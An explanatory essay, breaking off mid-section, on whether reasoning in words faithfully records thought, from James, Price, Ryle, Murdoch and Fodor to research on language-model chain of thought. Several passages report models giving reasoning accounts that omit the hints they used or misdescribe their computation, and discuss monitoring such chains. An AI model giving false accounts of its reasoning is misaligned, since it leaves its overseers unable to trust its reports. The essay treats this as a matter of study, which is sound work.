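# Whether reasoning in words is a faithful record of thought

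## What would it mean for words to report thought faithfully?

Verbal thinking is thinking in words, whether spoken aloud, said silently or written down. It often leaves text that others can read. A pupil hands in working with an answer, a judge publishes reasons with a ruling, and a chatbot may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it replies. Teachers, appeal courts and software engineers then treat this text as a record, meaning evidence of how the pupil, judge or chatbot reached the conclusion.

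One old reason to wonder how good that evidence is is that people often seem to grasp more than they have words for at the moment. The philosopher H. H. Price wrote in 1953 that thought "overflows" its symbols, which are the words, images, diagrams or gestures that stand for something in thinking. Whether this overflow makes words a poor record of thought depends on which of several quite different things the words were doing.

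### Words as medium, product and report

Suppose someone works out 17 × 24 in their head by rounding 17 up to 20. Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are 72, and 480 − 72 = 408. This is an ordinary way to multiply. In *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) gave students a session of mental multiplication and then asked how they had solved each problem. The questionnaire listed six strategies, including "rounding", with the example of solving 4 × 19 as 4 × 20 − 4. It also listed the standard school algorithm, which for 17 × 24 means adding 7 × 24 = 168 and 10 × 24 = 240 to get 408.

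While calculating, the person may mutter "four eighty" to keep hold of the number while working out the 72. The words are then a medium, in that part of the reasoning happens in them. The muttering may well be silent, making it inner speech, which Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define as the experience of language without audible articulation. Their review describes an influential model of working memory in which the sounds of words fade from a passive store within a second or two unless rehearsal renews them. When experimenters keep people's mouths busy, for instance by having them repeat the days of the week, they remember verbal material less well, so a person made to do this halfway through the sum might well lose the 480.

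Words can also be the intended product of the reasoning, such as "408" on the answer line or a neat solution for the teacher. They can also be a report, given when somebody asks afterwards, "How did you get that?"

The phrase "480 minus 72" could serve in any of these roles, and the phrase alone doesn't show which. If the words are a medium for the reasoning, the answer depends on them, so garbling them may make the answer wrong. If they are a report, they should depend on how the answer was reached, and a false report doesn't affect the answer because the calculation is already finished.

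In practice, the same words can both report reasoning and be part of it. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, distinguish thinking aloud, where people only voice what passes through their minds, from describing or explaining their thinking to someone else. They give typical fragments spoken by someone multiplying 24 × 36 mentally: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," "seven twenty." A reader who knows the school method can reconstruct most of the calculation (4 × 36 is 144, 20 × 36 is 720), but the speaker never mentions multiplying. Ericsson and Simon grant that such records are often rather incomplete. On their reading of the experiments, thinking aloud doesn't change the sequence of thoughts, whereas explaining changes it and mostly improves performance, because the explainer has to unpack ideas and put them in order. An explanation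 given along the way can therefore become part of the reasoning it describes. Writing can shape reasoning even further, and they note that many scientists call it the most effective way to develop their thinking, since they can criticise and revise thoughts on paper.

### Faithful, complete, plausible

A record is faithful when the considerations it names affected the conclusion in the way it says they did. It is complete when it leaves out nothing that affected the conclusion. It is plausible when it sounds like good reasoning. Here are four records that the person who subtracted 72 from 480 might leave.

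| Record | Faithful? | Complete? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "480 minus 72 is 408." | Yes | No | Partly: where did 480 come from? |
| "7 × 24 is 168, 10 × 24 is 240, and together they make 408." | No | No | Yes |
| "17 is 3 short of 20. Twenty 24s are 480, three are 72, and the difference is 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus "then I checked it by long multiplication" (no check took place) | No | Yes | Yes |

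An account can also be faithful and complete without being plausible. If a pupil copies the answer 408 from a classmate and writes "I copied it", the account is faithful and complete, but it shows no real reasoning behind the answer.

The long-multiplication record is the troublesome one because every line is correct and a teacher would give it full marks. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on AI systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers, points out that an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful if the system reached the same conclusion in a different way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which supplied much of the current vocabulary, Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the program arrived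 at it. A false account may be worse than none, since the judge will rely on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human opinion about the quality of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. Readers who judge an explanation by how good it looks are measuring plausibility. Similarly, rereading the long-multiplication record of the sum can't show that it is unfaithful, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. A slip might provide it. An answer of 552, which results from adding 72 to 480 instead of subtracting it, would point strongly to rounding. Researchers studying machines also have to rely on proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes, and different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

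Whether a record is complete depends on how much detail one wants. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses the same multiplication in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book. He points out that before taking any step, a reader already has a vague sense of the range, enough to dismiss 123 and 12,609 but not to rule out 568. Even the fullest record in the table omits this, and it doesn't explain how "three 24s" became 72.

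Some processing happens below that level, and nobody would think to mention it. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi found that a problem such as 3 × 17 activates the single-digit multiplications that share digits with it, most of them useless for the task, and that people are slower on problems with more of these related multiplications. They were slower whether they said they had remembered the answer or calculated it. Usually the interference affected only the time taken. But in one of the experiments, on problems that involve carrying, students were right about 88% of the time when there were few related multiplications and 85% when there were many, so the interference probably contributed to the occasional wrong answer, and no report would have included it.

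Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should expect an explanation to match the underlying process exactly. They prefer to ask how far, and in which kinds of cases, it can be relied on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) offers a working standard, which is that an explanation has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the same answer. This standard is lenient, since "480 minus 72" meets it and anyone can do the subtraction. Under a stricter test, the observer would also have to predict how the person would work out 18 × 24, and for that they would need to know about the rounding.

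### A warning about the word "faithful"

Research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, often uses "faithful" to mean both true and complete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for a model's written reasoning to count as faithful: the steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must disclose every critical cause, and they must follow the standards of correct reasoning. The paper says all four are necessary, but concedes that the last is not strict, since a model may really have reasoned badly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also makes completeness part of faithfulness, though it notes that the three properties it combines are logically independent. By definitions like these, the bare "480 minus 72" is unfaithful, though nothing in it is false.

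*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes "strict" from "relaxed" faithfulness. Under the strict standard, one minor omission makes the whole text unfaithful. Under the relaxed standard, the text must include the major steps or acknowledge the clue the model used. A common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful.

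The confusion can also make a failure sound milder than it was. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. Part of the model used something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60"), while other components calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues classify this as incompleteness, in a category they label "lossy, not false". But if no carrying took place, the description was false in the same way as the long-multiplication record. The model also gave this description in response to a question, so it is poor evidence about text that a model writes while working out an answer.

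### How a language model produces its words

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each typically a word or a piece of a word (*Mathematics of LLMs 2026*, 2026). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Understanding AI's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* compares these lists to map coordinates. Just as nearby cities have similar latitudes and longitudes, words with similar meanings have similar lists, so "cat" is close to "kitten" and "dog". The lists then go through a series of stages called layers. Each layer recalculates them using the tokens that came before, so the numbers come to reflect the context as well as the word. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one, and adds it to the text.

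The model then repeats the whole process with the text one token longer. *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) illustrates this with a film script whose AI character's lines have been torn off, and a machine that can predict the next word of any text. Someone feeds in the script, adds the predicted word, and repeats this with the longer script until the dialogue is complete. Because the choice of token usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different replies, as a textbook chapter from Manning points out.

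Such a model, asked for 17 × 24, may answer "408" straight away. Any multiplication then happened among the numbers in its layers, and there is no working to read. Or it may first write "20 × 24 = 480", which becomes part of the text that every later pass can use. This intermediate text is a chain of thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes it as text that models write to themselves while reasoning. Developers now train "reasoning models" specifically to write long chains of thought before they answer.

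Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information runs from earlier layers to later ones. A result that emerges in a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as the model's working memory. Short problems don't require this, though a model may write out steps for them anyway. Even for long problems, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning is in the text. Other reasoning that matters may remain in the layers, and a model could in principle use words in senses no human reader would recognise, though Korbak and colleagues think that models by default use them much as people do.

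A chain of thought is thus, at least some of the time, a medium the model reasons in, though readers are strongly tempted to take it for a report. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. "Explanatory" faithfulness requires that the text reflect how the model decided. "Causal" faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the text, which is possible only if the text comes first. METR suggests thinking of the chain much more as a scratchpad than as a narrative. Neither view guarantees that the chain is accurate, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) states that there is no specific reason why it must be. The post describes a similar case in which a student receives a note with the answer to an exam question, then writes a justification without mentioning the note. How often models do the same is an empirical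 question.

A model's chain of thought is in one respect a better record than what a person mutters while doing a sum. The person says only fragments of their thinking aloud, while the chain of thought, if one has the raw text, is itself input to the model's later passes. But each token is a single choice produced by many layers of numbers that the text doesn't show. Zaman and Srivastava call the result a lossy compression.

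Two questions remain for both people and models. Does thought include more than the words report, and if so, how does that affect the record? Unreported thought may make the record incomplete, but the record can still be faithful, because "480 minus 72" remains true whatever else went on around it. The problem is more serious if the unreported thought also leads people or models to write down the long multiplication instead.

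## What are the signs that thought outruns its words?

The main signs that thought includes more than its words are things people notice in themselves. William James described several of them in *The Stream of Consciousness*, a chapter of his *Psychology* (1892), and Price added others in *Thinking and Experience* (1953), where he wrote about thought overflowing its symbols. Both men described everyday experiences that they expected readers to recognise, and neither ran experiments on these points.

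Price had a reason to look for such experiences. In *Comment on "Price's Theory of the Concept"*, Price (1959) explained that one of his main aims had been to protest against philosophers who were turning the theory of knowledge into a theory of language. His claim about overflow was fairly modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price* quotes him as holding that some part of a thought is always symbolised, though "often only a small part". Unsymbolized thinking, which means having a definite thought with no awareness of any words, images or other symbols carrying it, would be much stranger, and a sceptic who doubts that it happens can accept much of what James and Price noticed.

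It helps to separate what people do in these cases, which a bystander could check, from what they feel, which only they can report.

### A forgotten name

Someone trying to remember a man's name can reject wrong names as soon as anyone suggests them. James described this state of mind as a gap, but an "intensely active" one. The person now and then has a tingling sense of being close, and may recall the rhythm of the name without its sounds, or have a faint sense of its first letter. One gap also feels different from another. James said that his state of mind when he couldn't think of "Spalding" was far removed from what it was when he couldn't think of "Bowles".

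A friend could easily check the rejections by reading out a list of surnames and seeing whether the person turns down the wrong ones and accepts "Spalding". If so, something in the person distinguishes the right name from the others even though they can't yet produce it. This shows only a little, because a thing can reject every wrong candidate without containing the right one, as a lock does with keys. People also recognise many things that they can't describe. According to C. D. Broad's 1954 review of the book, in *Critical Notes*, Price himself said that a person may recognise a friend by a certain look without being able to name or picture that look.

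A bystander can't check whether the gap left by Spalding's name feels different from the gap left by Bowles's, but it may well. Someone who has forgotten Spalding's name usually remembers other things about him, such as his face or the party where they met, and would remember different things about Bowles. The sceptic can say that these memories come as images and words. The rhythm and first letter are parts of the missing word, so remembering them is poor evidence of thinking without words.

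Forgetting a name also does little damage to a record of thought. The person still knows who they mean, and "the tall man who sold us the boat" usually identifies him as well as "Spalding" would. It would matter more if people lacked words for the reasons that led them to a conclusion.

### Meaning to say something

Thought seems to outrun its words briefly whenever people are about to speak. James asked his readers what an intention to say something is like before the words arrive. He thought it was entirely definite and different from every other intention, yet contained hardly any words or images. If the speaker waits, the words come and the intention disappears. But as they come, the speaker accepts those that agree with it and rejects those that don't.

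Suppose a committee member raises a hand during a discussion of a proposed car park, and the chair takes two other speakers first. The member hasn't composed a sentence yet, but if a neighbour whispers "Is it about the cost?", the member can shake their head straight away. When their turn comes, they may begin, "It'll increase the traffic... no, it'll move the parking to Mill Road." The member rejected the first version because it wasn't the point they had wanted to make, even though it was a perfectly good sentence and may be true.

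A sceptic can agree that the member had some standard in mind and ask what it consisted of. A mental picture of cars parked along Mill Road would be enough, or the words "Mill Road" in inner speech. James's "hardly any" allows for either. People also sometimes get the chair's attention and discover that they have no point to make, although they felt sure of having one a moment earlier. The correction is therefore better evidence than the feeling, but it doesn't show whether the final words report a thought that was already complete or help to complete it.

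James guessed that a good third of mental life consists of these quick glimpses of thoughts not yet put into words. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, and it isn't clear what he was counting, so it suggests only that he found the experience very common.

James also had some evidence that other people could observe. Someone reading a passage aloud for the first time usually stresses the right words, even when the stress depends on what comes later. In "I didn't ask *him*, I asked his sister", the stress on "him" makes sense only because "his sister" follows. James concluded that readers must have some sense of a sentence's form before they reach its end. After "no more" they expect "than", and after "however" they expect "yet" or "still".

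But he added that this kind of stress depends almost entirely on grammar, and that a person who couldn't understand four ideas in a book might still read it aloud with great expression. Good stress may therefore show only that the reader anticipates the shape of the sentence. The reader can also look ahead on the page while saying earlier words. A sceptic can accept that people prepare speech some way ahead. Slips of the tongue also suggest this, since a speaker who says "par cark" for "car park" has prepared a sound too early, but that sound is part of a word.

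### The "fringe" around a word

James thought that every word or image comes with a sense of how it relates to the rest of the thought, including where the thought came from and where it is heading. He called this the "fringe" and compared it to the overtones of a musical note, which listeners don't hear separately but which change how the note sounds. He wrote that people ought to speak of a feeling of "but" or "if" as readily as a feeling of blue.

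"The flat is small but cheap" and "The flat is small and cheap" describe the same flat, and any mental picture of it could be the same for both. Yet someone who understands English notices a contrast in the first sentence that the second lacks.

This is good evidence against the theory that thinking is a row of separate sensations and images, which James blamed on Hume among others. He compared that theory to describing a river as pailfuls and barrelfuls of water and forgetting the water that flows between them. The same evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that thought outruns words. The word "but" expresses the contrast, so a sceptic who believes that people think in words can accept this evidence.

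James also argued that the relations people notice are numberless and that no language can capture all their shades. This is plausible. "But", for example, covers both a flat that is small but cheap and a friend who promised to come but didn't. If James is right, some of what people grasp has no word of its own, so searching longer wouldn't find one. A whole sentence can often record what no single word can ("it's cheap, which makes up for the size"). It may still lose some of the shading, though it is hard to find an example in which that loss would have changed anyone's conclusion.

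The fringe can also be a misleading sign of understanding. James remembered a newspaper report that said the birds' morning song made the air "moist, cool, and pleasant". Birdsong can't do that, but he thought the hurried reporter probably hadn't noticed and that many readers hadn't either. In his view, correct grammar and words that seem to belong together are often enough to make a sentence feel meaningful. People can therefore feel that they understand something when there is nothing to understand. Someone who says "I understand the argument, I just can't put it into words" may be right, but feeling that they understand it doesn't prove that they do.

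Looking inward more carefully may not help. James compared catching a thought in motion to catching a snowflake in a warm hand, where it melts into a drop of water. He thought it unfair of doubters to demand that anyone hold such a thought still for inspection, and he may have been right. But if nobody can inspect these thoughts directly, the case for them has to rest mainly on what people can do, such as rejecting a wrong word or resuming an argument after an interruption.

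### Why first thoughts come in scraps

Price's observations have more to do with reasoning. Broad reports that Price distinguished three stages in thinking about a topic. People first work a problem out for themselves. Later they arrange their thoughts and put them carefully into words, for themselves or others. Finally the thoughts become familiar, and people simply repeat and apply them. The symbols people think with tend to be scrappy in the first stage and become scrappy again in the last.

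Habit explains why familiar thinking is fragmentary. A teacher who has proved the same theorem every year for twenty years may need only "and then the usual trick with the triangles", because she has said the steps in full many times and a few words now stand for all of them. Broad calls this "telescoping" in his review. But someone working something out for the first time has no full version to shorten, and the page may still show only an arrow, half a sentence and "no, other way round". On Price's view, this stage most deserves to be called thinking, so he couldn't dismiss it as a special case.

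The argument is good, but it depends on how new the problem is. The person Ericsson and Simon describe muttering "carry the 2" and "fourteen" may never have multiplied 24 by 36 before. But they had surely used the school method hundreds of times, so habit could easily explain why they said so little. People solve many new problems by combining old routines. To rule out habit, Price needs cases in which the steps are new as well as the problem.

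A sceptic can still reply that the words are fragmented because the thinking is. On this view, a person at the first stage has only pieces of an argument, and the words match those pieces quite well.

The scraps show that people can make progress on a problem, and sometimes solve it, while putting down far too little for anyone else to follow. Price's defender might answer that most of the full argument must have been there already, since the person can often write it out soon afterwards. But Ericsson and Simon pointed out that explaining can change the thinking, so the writing may have added what was missing.

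The pupil's neat working and the judge's published reasons are both written at the arranging stage, when the words are fullest and the writer may already know the answer. The judge's scribbles in the margins of the case papers are closer to the moment of decision but much harder to read. So the easiest records to follow may have been written too late to show how the writer reached the answer, though they may still be faithful.

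### Rejecting words before finding the right one

Broad also reports Price's observation that people groping for the right symbols reject some without hesitation before they have found any that will do. Someone describing how they felt when a friend turned up two hours late might reject "angry", then "hurt", and not think of a better word for a minute or so. They can't be comparing these words with the right word, because they haven't found it yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Price held that content not yet symbolised guides the search.

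This resembles the search for Spalding's name, but an observer has less to check. Anyone who knows Spalding can say whether "Bowles" was wrong, but the only evidence that "hurt" was wrong is that the person rejected it quickly and with confidence.

The person may also be checking each word against ordinary memories, images and other words. "Angry" might bring up a picture of shouting, but they remember having no wish to shout. "Hurt" might suggest that the friend was late on purpose, but they have just said that his train broke down. Price counted images as symbols too, so he would have to show that the images weren't guiding the search.

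Still, the sceptic has to concede that a thought isn't simply the words that eventually express it. The person hadn't found those words yet when they rejected "angry", so they must have been judging the candidates by something else.

### Seven or eight words at a time

The remaining observation, as Broad reports it, is that anyone can perceive or explicitly recall far fewer symbols within the specious present, the short stretch of time a person experiences as "now", than are needed to express any coherent thought. Yet people listening to an argument, or choosing their next word in one, plainly depend in some way on having the whole context in their thoughts.

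Broad's summary gives no figures, so the ones here are assumed. At 2.5 words a second, a moment lasting three seconds holds seven or eight words. A 200-word argument takes 80 seconds to say, so less than 4% of it is present in any one moment. Saying all of it in three seconds would require about 67 words a second. The exact length of the moment hardly matters, since even six seconds would hold only 15 words.

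Even a short sum can take more than eight words to explain. The full account of 17 × 24 was eighteen words long: "17 is 3 short of 20. Twenty 24s are 480, three are 72, and the difference is 408." When the speaker reaches "408", the last eight words are "three are 72, and the difference is 408", which no longer include "480". Anyone who understands "the difference" must still have the 480 in some form.

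The record can be complete even if Price is right, because his observation is about what a thinker has in mind while speaking or listening. By the end of the 80 seconds, all two hundred words have been recorded, and a reader of the transcript can go back to any of them. The transcript holds more of the argument's wording than the speaker had in mind at any one moment.

A person doing the sum can keep track by repeating the 480 in inner speech, but nobody can do that with two hundred words. People can recite the alphabet without having all 26 letters in mind, because each letter brings up the next. The committee member could get through a long speech in a similar way, by holding on to the seven words "it moves the parking to Mill Road" and remembering each further point on reaching it. So the arithmetic doesn't show that something already there in full must guide the succession of symbols,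 a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Price.

Still, arguing is more flexible than reciting. If someone interrupts the committee member with an unexpected question, they can answer it, drop a later point the answer has made unnecessary, and resume in the right place. They may also notice that their next sentence would contradict something they said a minute ago. The parts of the argument that aren't in words at that moment must somehow be affecting the choice of words.

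The sceptic can accept this too, by saying that the rest of the argument is stored in memory and affects what the member says without being part of what the member is thinking just then. Everyone knows many things that they aren't thinking about. The dispute is over whether the member also has some awareness, while saying one sentence, of where the others are going. Price thought so, and described this awareness as a felt readiness to say or picture certain things and to reject others.

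## What is in thought besides the words?

Price proposed felt readiness to replace a much older explanation, which he called the classical theory of thinking. On that theory, people can reject "angry" before finding a better word because they are already aware of the thought itself and can see that the word doesn't fit it.

### Inspecting concepts

According to the classical theory, someone who thinks about dogs when none are around is inspecting something with the mind, much as one inspects a dog with the eyes. The thing inspected is either a universal, meaning whatever all dogs have in common, or a concept or "abstract idea" of a dog. Words are labels added afterwards, so someone who uses the word "dog" correctly without inspecting anything is talking but not thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Price names Locke and Kant among the philosophers he had in mind.

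As Broad explained in *Critical Notes*, this accounts for the evidence well. The committee member who objects to the car park has a whole pattern of connected concepts in mind, and can therefore keep track of a long argument while saying a few words of it at a time.

Price accepted the evidence but not the theory. When he thought about absent dogs or triangles, he looked in his mind for an object of this kind and couldn't find one. He also thought it very odd to suggest that anyone could inspect being-a-dog with no dog there to have it.

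Some versions of the theory also have trouble explaining how two people can think the same thing. If universals exist independently of thinkers, everyone can inspect the same one, but these versions put the abstract idea inside the thinker's mind. Price pointed out that there would then be as many abstract ideas of a dog as there are occasions when somebody thinks of one. He didn't regard this objection as decisive, but Broad took it more seriously. Broad said it made Locke's account of mathematical knowledge almost impossible to make sense of, presumably because each person who thought about triangles would be studying a different object.

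Price's main objection depends on his introspection being reliable, which James had given reasons to doubt. It is still a strong objection to this theory, because something that nobody ever notices doing can hardly be called inspection. A defender could reply that the inspection is unconscious, but that would be a different theory, similar to one Jerry Fodor later developed.

Price also suggested that intelligent people had believed in these objects because thinking of a dog with no dog present seemed fishy to them, so they supplied a substitute for the thinker to look at. He thought philosophers who say people think in mental pictures make the same mistake.

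If the classical theory were true, it would be clear that a verbal record should match the pattern of concepts in the thought. But even a record that matched it exactly might not be faithful. A judge could understand all the legal arguments, describe them exactly, and decide the case out of dislike for the defendant. The published reasons would then describe what the judge was thinking about, but not what caused the ruling.

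### Being ready to speak

Price's alternative starts from a different account of concepts. He thought that having the concept of a dog means being able to do various things, above all to recognise a dog when one turns up, but also to picture or draw dogs, talk about them and understand what others say about them. These abilities are dispositions, which a person has even when not using them, just as a glass is brittle even when nothing is breaking it.

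Price added that a disposition can be partly active. His example was a cat watching a mouse, ready to respond one way if the mouse moves in one direction and another way if it moves differently. The cat doesn't need to rehearse either response. People can be in similar states, and Price thought they can often feel that they are.

Price used the same idea to explain how a mental picture can stand for something general. A picture of a particular fox terrier looks too much like that terrier to represent all dogs equally well. But someone thinking about dogs in general is ready to replace it with a picture of a spaniel or a greyhound, and to stop it from turning into a cat. Price credited Hume with a version of this idea, in which the other images are "present in power" but not "present in fact".

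On this account, the committee member waiting to speak has nothing to inspect. They are prepared to say certain things about parking, to shake their head at "Is it about the cost?" and to carry on after an interruption. Price said something similar in his later book *Belief* (1969) about considering a proposition without yet believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his best answer was that the person feels ready to work out what would follow if it were true. Someone who hears "the bridge is closed" is ready to conclude that the buses will have to go round, even if they never draw that conclusion.

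But a readiness to speak may not be specific enough to reject a wrong word. The member rejected "it'll increase the traffic" in favour of "it'll move the parking to Mill Road". A general feeling of being about to speak couldn't make such a fine distinction, since much the same feeling comes before almost any sentence.

The disposition can probably be much more specific than the feeling. Price noticed that a skilled tennis player's reactions are adjusted to minute differences in what the player sees, and few players could describe those differences. English speakers reject "a red big car" at once, although most have never heard of a rule about the order of adjectives. So a readiness could be exact enough to reject a word even if it feels vague. This is a problem for Price, because the feeling then plays little part in rejecting words. The feeling is also weak evidence of what a person is ready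 to say, which would explain how people can feel sure that they have a point and then find that they have none.

An appeal to readiness also risks explaining nothing. If somebody asks why the person rejected "hurt", answering that they were ready to reject it doesn't help much. A useful answer would have to describe what made them ready to reject that word and not another. For single words, Price could point to past learning, since anyone who has learned to use "hurt" has learned when not to use it. But nobody has learned to make this particular objection to this particular car park. The member must have put that disposition together from older ones, and calling the result a readiness doesn't explain how.

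If Price is right, there may be no original wording, or anything like wording, for a record to copy. Several sentences might express the same readiness equally well. A record can still be wrong, because readiness includes what a person would do if things were different. Suppose the council offers to ban non-residents from parking on Mill Road. If the member drops the objection, that is good evidence that the parking was what mattered. If they immediately find another reason to oppose the car park, parking probably wasn't their only reason.

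### Ryle's clown and Rodin's Thinker

Gilbert Ryle, Price's contemporary at Oxford, thought it was often a mistake to look for something behind the words. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) discusses a clown who trips over on purpose. Ryle argued that the clown is doing one thing, tumbling cleverly, and that no separate act of thinking, which he called a "shadow-operation", has to go on in the clown's head to control it.

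Ryle said much the same about arithmetic. A boy who works out a sum aloud is calculating, not just giving outward signs of a calculation going on elsewhere. Doing it silently gives him some privacy, but Ryle thought this affected the quality of the reasoning no more than a writer's choice between pencil and pen. Silent words aren't a sure sign of thinking, since people can babble in their heads as well as aloud.

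Ryle didn't think that the words were all that mattered. A parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and a boy daydreaming about cricket might give the same answer by rote as a boy who is working the problem out. For Ryle, the difference lies in how they do it and what they can do. The boy who is working it out is taking care, and would probably notice a slip or manage a slightly different sum. A boy could therefore write "408" on the answer line with or without thinking, and looking for a hidden event isn't the way to find out which he did.

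This works less well for a person who sits still and says nothing. Ryle knew this, and *Ryle remembered*, in the London Review of Books, describes silent reflection as the problem he felt he had left unsolved. He returned to it for years, usually by discussing *The Thinker*, Rodin's statue of a seated man with his chin in his hand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out the answer Ryle reached. Suppose a man is murmuring scraps of geometry to himself. That is the thinnest true description of what he is doing. A thicker one is that he is trying out these steps to find out whether they lead to a proof. Ryle compared him to a statesman who ends a war by signing a treaty. The statesman is doing much more than writing his surname, but he isn't doing a second thing separate from the signing.

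Ryle treated the meaning of words in the same way. A penny is more than a metal disc, since people can buy things with it, but it isn't a disc plus some invisible extra object. Likewise, he thought a word is more than a noise, but it isn't a noise plus a separate meaning. He even denied that words are symbols, if that means they stand in for something else.

Ryle would therefore probably have said that Price's "overflow" is what the thick description adds to the thin one. This explanation fits the scraps that people write while solving a problem. "No, other way round" makes little sense unless the reader knows what the writer was trying to do. The explanation is less helpful for the person who rejects "angry". Ryle could say that they are trying the word out and finding that it won't do, but that doesn't explain how they can tell.

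Ryle held that accounts of thinking should be "histories, not chronicles", giving the plot without having to list every word or image. Someone who explains that they rounded 17 up to 20 can leave out the muttering, but their account must still be true. The person who claimed to have checked the sum by long multiplication did no long multiplication, aloud or silently, so that claim is false on Ryle's view too.

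He accepted that some remarks about oneself are not really reports. In his view, someone who says "I feel depressed" to a friend is moping in conversation, and the friend would be wrong to ask how they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that listeners judge such remarks by whether the speaker is sincere. Sincerity is the wrong test for a record of reasoning, because a judge who attributes a ruling to a point of law may be sincere and still be wrong about what decided it.

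### Murdoch's reply

Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, answered Ryle in "Thinking and Language", a paper she gave at a 1951 symposium in which he also took part. Jamieson (2023), in *Paradox and Discovery*, shows that Murdoch agreed with a good deal of his view. She granted that people can say a fully worked-out thought aloud, and that they often judge each other's intentions correctly from behaviour and circumstances. She objected that this covers only part of what people call thinking.

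The words that pass through someone's head can differ from what they say when asked what they were thinking. Jamieson illustrates this with a person brooding over their childhood who has only the word "Rosebud" in mind, the name of an old sled. Repeating the word would tell a listener almost nothing. To share the thought, the person has to compose an explanation, using many words that weren't in their head before.

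Murdoch's own example was reading a stanza of John Clare's poem "Summer Images". She described a "smooth delicate suspense" and then a sense of chaotic expansion at the last line, and said that such an experience "overflows its verbal content". Unlike in Price's examples, nothing is missing from the words, but the reader is aware of something about the stanza that it doesn't state.

According to Jamieson, Murdoch thought it literally false that language is a coarse net through which experience slips, but believed the picture drew attention to real difficulties. One is that people reach for stock phrases. Someone who has lain awake all night over bad news may say they are "in a fog", which is true but leaves out the phrases from the news that keep coming back to them. If they later find a better description, perhaps one borrowed from a poet, then language could express what they couldn't say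 on the first day.

Murdoch thought that a good description of an experience doesn't have to match a hidden object, but can still be more or less true. She judged such descriptions by their "adequacy, richness, flexibility", which depend on how truthfully and imaginatively the person recalls the experience.

Jamieson's most relevant example comes from George Eliot's *Daniel Deronda*. Gwendolen hesitates to throw a lifebelt to the husband she detests, and he drowns. She cares very much whether she intended his death at that moment. Jamieson suggests that Gwendolen might avoid the question by telling herself that women panic in an emergency.

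This is hard for Ryle because a few seconds' hesitation fits panic and intention equally well. What Gwendolen did before and afterwards might help an observer decide, but she seems to be asking about something that happened in those seconds. It is also hard for Murdoch, because if there is no hidden original, it isn't clear what would make "I panicked" false. The richness of an account is closer to a test of plausibility than of truth, since a gifted storyteller could describe a panic that never happened more richly than most people could describe a real one. Murdoch makes a good case that Gwendolen could get her own mind wrong, but gives other people little help in finding out whether Gwendolen has.

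### A code that nobody hears

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, brought back the inner process that Ryle had tried to get rid of. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an unconscious code with its own vocabulary and grammar, and translate from it when they speak English or French. Philosophers often call this code "Mentalese".

Fodor took thinking to be a kind of computation, and a computation needs symbols to work on. These can't be English words, because babies and animals solve problems without knowing any. He also argued that a child learning the word "dog" has to guess what it applies to, and can guess correctly only if the child already has some way of representing dogs. In later work he stressed that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob, for example, can also think that Bob loves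 Ann. This is what we would expect if thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that can be rearranged.

This easily explains overflow. The committee member could have the complete objection in the code but only "Mill Road" in English. Someone who tries the word "angry" and rejects it has compared its meaning with the coded thought, without knowing how, and found that they differ. Price looked inward and found no concepts, but this is no objection, since Fodor never expected anyone to find them that way.

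Critics have asked what understands the code, if understanding English requires translating it into something else. Fodor replied that nothing has to, just as a computer runs its machine code without understanding it. This seems right. The argument about learning is more doubtful, because it suggests that people are born with nearly all their simple concepts, including ones for things invented only recently. The argument about Ann and Bob shows at most that thoughts have parts. They needn't be sentences, since a map also has parts, and one can swap two towns on it.

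If Fodor is right, every piece of reasoning has an original that includes the steps that actually led to the conclusion, and a faithful record would translate those steps correctly. But the thinker can't consult the original. Someone who rounded 17 up to 20 and then describes the standard school method has mistranslated, and might not find the mistake even by looking inward more carefully.

### Is inner speech where conscious thinking happens?

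A code of this kind would leave open what people are conscious of when they think, and inner speech is an obvious candidate. *The activity view of inner speech* (Martínez-Manrique and Vicente, 2015) distinguishes two accounts of what inner speech is for.

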